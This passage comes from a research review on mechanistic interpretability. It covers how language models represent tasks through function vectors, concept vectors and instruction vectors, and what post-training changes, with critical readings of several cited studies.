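In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity near zero) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of prompt. The vectors still grouped by prompt type when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter, so the kind of answer doesn't explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, partly because the researchers had chosen the heads for this property using the same prompts. Injecting the vectors into new prompts is a fairer test.

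#### What each vector does when injected

Each test prompt contained three demonstrations of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two of English-to-French translation. The query could belong to either task, and the models tended to translate it. The researchers then added a vector for the first concept at the last token. They built each vector from one to five attention heads and multiplied it by 10 or 15.

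For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows the tokens whose probabilities rose most after each antonym vector, in percentage points:

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
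| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded the relation and also made French output more likely. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model output an opening bracket.

With the other prompts, function vectors again had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that changed less with the source format. In a Spanish version, where the competing task was translation into English, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give Spanish antonyms. The vectors can't simply have favoured English words, because the wrong answer was in English.

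Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors only strengthen one that the prompt already shows. A concept vector may instead weaken the translation task, so that the demonstrated antonyms determine the answer. Injecting the synonym vector into the antonym prompts would distinguish these explanations, because if the vector only weakened translation, the model should still produce "sweet".

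#### Whether orthogonal vectors can share a task

Function vectors could share an abstract task representation despite their low similarity between formats, because a large format component could hide it. Opiełka and colleagues conclude, roughly, that they share none, arguing that a shared concept should be detectable by cosine similarity.

Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part with squared length F and a task part with squared length T, and that different parts are orthogonal. The similarity between two vectors is then

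- F/(F + T) for different tasks in the same format
- T/(F + T) for the same task in different formats.

These two numbers add up to 1. If the first is 0.90, as in Llama 3.1 70B, the second is only 0.10, even though the task part is identical in both formats. So two function vectors could be nearly orthogonal and still contain the same representation of "antonym". Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the function vectors would be a better test.

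Patching between formats gives some support to this possibility. When a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts was inserted into corrupted open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. With outputs from French prompts, the rise was 0.41. Outputs from a different format therefore contained something the model could use. Patching from open-ended English into multiple choice produced a rise of at most 0.02. Answering a multiple-choice question also requires comparing the options and finding the right letter, which answering an open-ended prompt does not.

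The heads from these patches were again mostly function-vector heads, and none were among the top five concept heads. So some of the same heads contribute to a task in several formats, even though their outputs look very different.

### Whether different tasks use the same heads

Todd and colleagues used one list of attention heads for every task, which could hide differences between tasks. When Da Silva and colleagues mapped the heads' effects task by task, a few heads in GPT-J mattered for all the tasks shown, but in Llama-3.1 8B the important heads varied by task. The shared list may therefore suit GPT-J better than newer models.

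Park and colleagues tested sharing more directly. They kept the query and the averaged head outputs from one task, such as English to German, but patched only the heads they had selected for another task. The table shows accuracy on English to German. The last column gives the range for the three worst selections among all 57 tasks.

| Model | Heads chosen for German | Heads chosen for French | Heads chosen for Spanish | Three worst choices |
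|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 23.6–30.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 67.8% | 63.3% | 0.9–3.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.1% | 75.6% | 78.4% | 3.4–8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.2% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 0.0–17.2% |

Heads chosen for French or Spanish worked as well for German as those chosen for German. In Qwen3-32B, the heads for picking out an adjective and for naming a musician's instrument were among the worst choices, and the model translated almost nothing with them.

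The worst three of 57 choices are extreme cases, though, and some unrelated tasks shared usable heads. In Mixtral, heads chosen for capitalising words gave 80.6% on English to French translation, against 82.2% for heads chosen for translation itself. Each selection also contains about half of all the heads in the model. These results therefore don't show that each family of tasks has its own small group of heads.

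Llama-3.1-8B scored below chance when it used attention heads selected for an opposite task. It had to pick the only verb from a list with four adjectives. The averaged outputs came from that same task, but the heads had been selected for picking an adjective from a list of three words. The model was right 1.0% of the time, whereas choosing a word from the list at random would give 20%. Losing the task should not by itself make the model do so much worse than guessing, unless it gave words from outside the list. The choice of heads may itself have pushed it towards adjectives, which is plausible because a trained selection can induce tasks even with random vectors. If so, two selections could share many heads and still have opposite effects.

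*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) also tested translation, using ordinary function vectors in three multilingual models. A vector for translating English into one language improved the rank of correct words in other languages too, though a better rank doesn't mean that the model gives the right word. The different translation directions shared most of their top attention heads. The tokens that gained most came from several languages, so the vector seems to promote translation in general without fully specifying the language. Opiełka and colleagues saw something similar in their larger models, where function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did.

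Sharing across languages extends beyond translation. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for classifying emotions carry over between languages, although they don't fully replace demonstrations.

### Finding what "not" applies to

Nearly all of these tasks have short answers that depend on one word or one item in a list. Understanding "I do not call customer service often" depends more on sentence structure, because the reader has to know which words "not" applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on negated sentences from online reviews, including product reviews. In one task, the model had to find the negation word. In the others, it had to identify the part of the sentence which that word negates (the scope) by copying it out, putting brackets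 around it or giving its last word.

The researchers first measured accuracy with ten demonstrations and compared it with simple rules, such as always answering "not" or treating everything after the negation as affected:

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
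| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |

They then applied function vectors and task vectors to zero-shot prompts, counting only sentences the model had answered correctly with demonstrations. For finding the negation word, the vectors restored about 90% of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For scope, the vectors restored between none and half, depending on the model and output format.

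The success is less impressive because always answering "not" is right for 64.7% of the sentences, about as often as either model is. A vector that only made "not" more likely could therefore score well, especially if most of the sentences the models answered correctly contained "not".

Some of the failures are also hard to interpret. With demonstrations, neither model gave the last word of the scope as accurately as the rule that always takes the last word of the sentence. The models may never have inferred the task, in which case there was no good representation to extract. Qwen3-4B's results on copying and bracketing are more informative, because it clearly beat the simple rules on both tasks with demonstrations, yet transfer was still poor. These answers are several tokens long, and the effect of an inserted state can fade as the model generates them. The results therefore don't show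 whether Qwen3-4B lacks a compact representation of scope or needs further information while it produces the answer.

### One representation per task or several

Models seem to represent a task in several overlapping ways, rather than through a single abstract representation that triggers the task in any format. The function vector for antonyms extracted from French prompts produces French antonyms, and the one extracted from multiple-choice prompts produces a bracket. Concept vectors depend much less on the format, but they barely work unless the prompt already demonstrates the task. Related tasks, such as translation into different languages, rely on many of the same components.

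These representations may still have a common source. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which would then prepare an answer in the right format. They also suggest that the concept heads may be a backup that normally contributes little. Researchers could test the first idea by removing the concept heads from a run with demonstrations. If the function-vector heads depend on the concept heads, the outputs of the function-vector heads should then carry less information about the relation in every format.

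## Written instructions and the effect of post-training

People usually ask a chatbot for an antonym instead of giving it examples. The prompts "Give the antonym: fast →" and "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" have the same answer, so a model with a single representation of the task might form it from either one. However, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts differ, which is a reason to doubt this. Switching from examples to an instruction is also a bigger change than switching layouts, because an instruction names the rule without demonstrating it.

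Models learn to follow instructions reliably in post-training, the stages that come after text prediction. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers. Researchers can compare a model before and after these stages to see whether post-training teaches it to execute tasks or only makes an existing ability easier to trigger.

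### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd and colleagues' method from demonstrations to instructions. They had a large Llama model write many instructions for each of 50 tasks, then kept the five that worked best for each model they studied.

The researchers tested each attention head on uninformative prompts. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with random tokens about as probable as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. They then selected the 20 heads that did most to restore the right answer and summed their average outputs into a vector. In the best models, adding this vector to zero-shot prompts raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Vectors from instructions worked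 poorly on shuffled-label prompts, where vectors from demonstrations did well.

In Llama-3.2-3B, seven of the top 20 attention heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B, four were. These counts were the same before and after post-training. Davidson and colleagues conclude, correctly, that the two kinds of prompt use mostly different heads. But the overlap is about ten times what chance would produce, since two random lists of 20 heads from either model would share fewer than one on average.

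Some of the difference may come from the test prompts. Unlike shuffled-label prompts, random tokens and Wikipedia passages don't show what kind of word the answer should be, so a head that only makes adjectives more likely would help more in the instruction test. The three kinds of uninformative text led to similar lists of heads, but none reliably indicated the kind of answer expected.

The researchers also combined heads selected for one kind of prompt with outputs from the other. They averaged the outputs of the heads selected for instructions over prompts with demonstrations, and those of the heads selected for demonstrations over prompts with instructions. Both mixtures worked less well than the matched vectors, but the first usually did better than the second. The heads selected for instructions therefore seem to carry some task information in prompts with demonstrations too, while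 those selected for demonstrations are less useful when the model has only an instruction.

Adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in every main model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers had added them at an unsuitable layer. This suggests the two vectors carry different information. But in some models and tests, adding one vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention.

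### How the choice of heads changes the result

Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, kept the instructions but changed how they selected the heads and where they put the outputs. They tested tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

Their selection method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the answer and divides credit for it among the components that produced it. For each head, they counted only the credit that passed through the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, while patching takes a separate run for every head, so their method was about 500 times as fast. It also raised average accuracy by up to 19.4 percentage points.

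Pham and colleagues' second change was to put each head's average output back at that head's own place in the network instead of adding the sum at one layer. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. Todd and colleagues had found little overall difference between these two options with demonstrations, so the choice may matter more for instructions. The information from an instruction may be spread over more heads, which would fit Davidson and colleagues' finding that the top heads for instructions had much smaller individual effects than the top heads for demonstrations.

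The two selection methods chose mostly different heads from the same instructions, but they reached similar accuracy when they selected heads separately for each task. This weakens the argument from overlap, because two methods can find largely different heads even for one kind of prompt. Finding different heads for instructions and demonstrations therefore doesn't show that the model represents the task in two ways.

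Pham and colleagues also examined 41 wrong answers on antonyms and found that 26 were either synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil", or prefixes, such as "un-", that could begin a correct antonym. Accepting these would raise accuracy to 96%. Strict scoring on the first token can therefore make a vector look less effective than it is.

### A task state formed before the query

Davidson and colleagues took their vectors from the last token of the prompt, after the model had read the query. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) instead studied the hidden states at the last token of the instruction, which comes before the query. They call these states instruction vectors.

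A transformer of this kind can attend only to earlier tokens, so an instruction vector can't contain the answer or anything else about the query. In many other transplants, the copied state may already have held the answer.

The researchers used the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-2, an open model, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They paired tasks that take the same input. For example, one pair was giving an adjective's antonym and giving its comparative form, and another was naming an animal's typical colour and saying whether it can fly.

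1. Run the model on an instruction and a query, and save the hidden states at the full stop or colon that ends the instruction.
2. Run it on a filler token followed by the same query, with no instruction.
3. Run the second prompt again, replacing the filler token's state at one or more layers with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the right answer moves up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

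The main measure was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and so on. In the 7B models, the best transplants from one or two layers raised it by 0.08 to 0.10 for antonyms. A rise of 0.1 could mean that the right answer went from far down the list to first place in one prompt out of ten, or to tenth place in all of them. The instruction vectors had an effect, but it was far too small to replace the instruction.

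#### When two layers do more than their sum

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that some pairs of layers had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, or

effect(i and j) > effect(i) + effect(j)

They call this superadditivity. One example is layers 3 and 7 in the 1B models on the question of whether an animal can fly.

Patching one component at a time can miss such combinations, because a search that tests each layer separately could discard two layers that work only together. The usual method for building function vectors has the same weakness, because it ranks heads by their separate effects. Adding up separate scores would also misrepresent how much each component contributes, since the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

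The interaction may occur because the query tokens need the instruction at more than one depth. If researchers patch only layer 7, the query tokens have just the filler to attend to in the first few layers. If they patch only layer 3, the later layers at that position have to work from the copied state and cannot attend to the words of the instruction.

However, the evidence for superadditivity is weaker than it looks. Reciprocal rank alone can create the effect. Suppose the right answer starts at rank 50, either layer alone moves it to rank 10, and both together move it to rank 1. The separate gains are 0.08 each, but the joint gain is 0.98, even if the two layers add equal amounts to the answer's logit. The researchers also measured logits, which avoid this problem, and describe the same pattern. But their tables include pairs of layers whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their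 separate effects. In the 7B DPO model, on the flying task, layer 0 alone raised the right answer's logit by 4.05 and layer 1 alone by 3.44, but both together by only 4.41.

The paper reports that superadditivity is statistically significant for every model and task, often with p-values near 10⁻²⁰⁰, but the test seems to contain an error. For each prompt, the researchers recorded a 1 if the pair did at least as well as the sum and a 0 otherwise. If half of 100 prompts score 1, the average is 0.5, which is no evidence either way. Comparing 0.5 with 50, as though the average were a percentage, gives

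t = (0.5 − 50) / √(0.25/99) ≈ −985

The paper reports exactly this value for layers 3 and 7 on the flying task in the 1B DPO model. The pair may therefore have exceeded the sum in only about half of the prompts, though it could still have exceeded it on average if the difference was large in some of them. Either way, these p-values don't strengthen the case against testing components separately.

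### Whether only tuned models use the state

In their introduction, Bigoulaeva and colleagues make the stronger claim that a pretrained model can build the same task-specific states, but that instruction tuning is "indispensable" for enabling those states to select a circuit. A circuit here is the set of components that then processes the query.

The first half of the claim has reasonable support. The researchers produced 200 paraphrases of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The probe was right more than 98% of the time in both base and tuned models, though it could have relied on words that the paraphrases share.

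The second half conflicts with some of the paper's own results. If base models couldn't use these states, transplanting them should do little. The table shows the largest rise in reciprocal rank from patching three layers at once in the 1B models:

| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Comparative form | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Animal's colour | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
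| Whether the animal can fly | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Measured by rank, the transplant worked about as well in the base model as in the tuned models, and much better on the flying task. Measured by logits, it worked better in the tuned models. In the 7B models, the best one- or two-layer transplant raised the right answer's logit on the flying task by 0.66 in the base version, 4.11 after SFT and 5.36 after DPO. The researchers relied mainly on rank because a transplant can raise the logits of all tokens together.

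The evidence about circuits comes from a separate analysis, which the researchers ran only on the 1B models because of memory limits. They traced paths from each prompt token to the output, following each attention head only to the one or two positions it attended to most. They approximated the nonlinear parts of the network with linear maps that hold near the current input, and kept the paths that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

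Many of these paths started at the end of the instruction. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction has two sentences, "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly" and a request to print "yes" or "no", and most paths started at the first full stop, where the question is already complete. The model therefore seems to summarise an instruction as soon as it can, before the query appears.

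The researchers next compared which heads took part in the paths for antonyms and for comparatives. If the instruction selects a circuit, the heads should be similar in early layers and differ later. If tuning is indispensable for this, the later difference should appear only in the tuned models. The table shows the overlap at the end of the instruction, where 1 means the same heads were active for both tasks:

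| Positions followed per head | Model | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Base | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| One | SFT | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| One | DPO | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Two | Base | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Two | SFT | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Two | DPO | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In layers 6–9, the tuned models use more distinct heads for the two tasks than the base model does. In layers 10–15, the result depends on how many positions the researchers followed, and with two positions the base model separates the tasks most. Tuning may therefore shift the separation to earlier layers, but the base model also separates the tasks.

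The analysis also involves no intervention. To show that the instruction vector selects the circuit, researchers would have to replace the antonym state with the comparative one and check whether the heads for comparatives became active. The heads might differ for some other reason, such as the different answers the two tasks require.

### Where an instruction takes effect

An instruction could change how a model reads the query or how it uses the query to produce an answer. In the antonym example, the instruction might alter the representation of "fast", or it might act only at the arrow. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 models in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*.

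The researchers used five yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a described situation is plausible. They put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four demonstrations. For each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the correct judgement from the text tokens and from the output tokens.

Probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points on the text across the three kinds of prompt, and by up to ±2.2 points on the output tokens. The researchers then compared probe accuracy with the models' accuracy across models, tasks and prompts, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.62 for the output tokens and −0.15 for the text. The models tended to answer better when the output tokens contained more information about the right judgement, but more information in the text was not associated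 with better answers.

The contrast is smaller across individual items within a single task. On the plausibility task, for instance, τ was 0.70 for output tokens and 0.29 for the text, and on the grammar task it was 0.56 and 0.37. So what the model encodes as it processes the text is somewhat related to its answers.

Part of the strong correlation at the output may also arise because a probe on an output token can detect the answer in the token itself, such as the word "yes". Consistent with this, the probes on output tokens agreed with the model's answers most often in the earliest layers, where a hidden state mostly represents its own token.

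#### Blocking attention to the instruction

Waldis and colleagues tested the difference by intervening on prompts that began with the instruction. They blocked attention to it either from the tokens of the text alone or from every later token:

| Attention blocked | Change in the model's accuracy | Change in probe accuracy, text | Change in probe accuracy, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the text only | −4.0 points | −0.8 points | Not stated as an average |
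| From all later tokens | −58.0 points | −0.8 points | −3.0 points |

The first row is the better evidence. On average, the models judged the text almost as well when they had read it without access to the instruction, as long as the output position could still attend to the instruction. On the grammar task, however, accuracy fell by 13 points.

The second row is weaker evidence about task execution. With the instruction first, the models were right about 66% of the time, so a fall of 58 points leaves 8%. Answering "yes" or "no" at random would give about 50%, so the models must have largely stopped giving yes/no answers, presumably because they no longer had access to the request for one. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the drop combines the loss of the task with the loss of the answer format, and they treat it as an upper bound.

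These results fit the separation that Hendel and colleagues proposed, in which later layers apply a task representation to a query that the model has encoded independently. They are also compatible with the model forming a summary at the end of the instruction, since the output position can attend to that summary directly. But the evidence covers only yes/no judgements. A model might need to process a text differently when the instruction asks for something more specific, such as every date in a contract.

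### Comparing base and tuned models

Waldis and colleagues repeated their probe measurements on base models. Base and tuned models had similar amounts of task information at the tokens of the text, though tuned models had slightly more in the upper layers. At the output tokens, tuned models had substantially more. The researchers take this as support for the view that post-training mostly changes how a model expresses what it has already encoded. Part of the difference at the output tokens could have a simpler cause, since a base model that doesn't answer "yes" or "no" produces other words at the probed positions.

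Davidson and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They extracted function vectors from tuned models that were given written instructions, then added these vectors to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose almost to the level that the same vectors produced in the tuned versions. In the Llama-3.2 base models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy, although the 3B base model did respond to vectors extracted from its own runs.

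The same vector was used for every query in a task, so where the transplant worked, the base model's later layers must have found the individual answers. Those models lacked a good enough signal from the written instruction. Davidson and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 7B at successive stages of post-training. Vectors from instructions worked better after SFT and better again after DPO, while the final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Vectors from demonstrations worked in all four versions.

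Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose that a base model forms the task state but can't use it to select a circuit. Davidson and colleagues' results point to a different gap, since several base models can use a suitable vector but are worse at forming one from an instruction. This second account has better support because it rests on an intervention. It is also compatible with the probe's success in base models, since a probe may be able to read a state that the model can't use.

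Studies of other behaviour also suggest that post-training mostly adjusts machinery that already exists:

- Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, examined how three families of models choose between a false statement in the prompt and what they learned in training. Tuned models rejected short false statements far more often than base models did, but the underlying circuit was preserved.
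- In Llama-3.1-8B, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that post-training left the heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged and strengthened those that carry an opinion stated in the prompt.
- *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compared the connections that matter most for anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The overlap between base and tuned models was 0.64–0.66, only a little below the 0.66–0.71 between low and high anchors within one model.
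- *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes a similar pattern and cites work in which DPO routed around a pretrained ability and left it in place.

Post-training can preserve a circuit and still change the model in important ways. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning changes which relationships attention heads capture and rotates the representations in MLPs towards users' tasks. Davidson and colleagues found that in base models, the heads that mattered only for instructions were several layers deeper on average than those for demonstrations, but after post-training they were at almost the same depth. The researchers suggest that post-training creates another way of inferring the task and leaves the older route from demonstrations largely as it was.

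For simple word tasks, post-training seems to improve how models turn a written instruction into a task representation more than how they turn that representation into an answer. Base models can already do these tasks from demonstrations, so the results don't show whether post-training can add the ability to execute harder ones.

Swapping the hidden states at the end of an instruction between a base model and its tuned version would test the two explanations for why the tuned version follows instructions better. If the tuned model's state for an antonym instruction makes the base model give antonyms, the base model can use such a state, and tuning mainly helps to form it. If the base model's state produces antonyms only in the tuned model, the base model already forms the state, and tuning teaches the later layers to use it.
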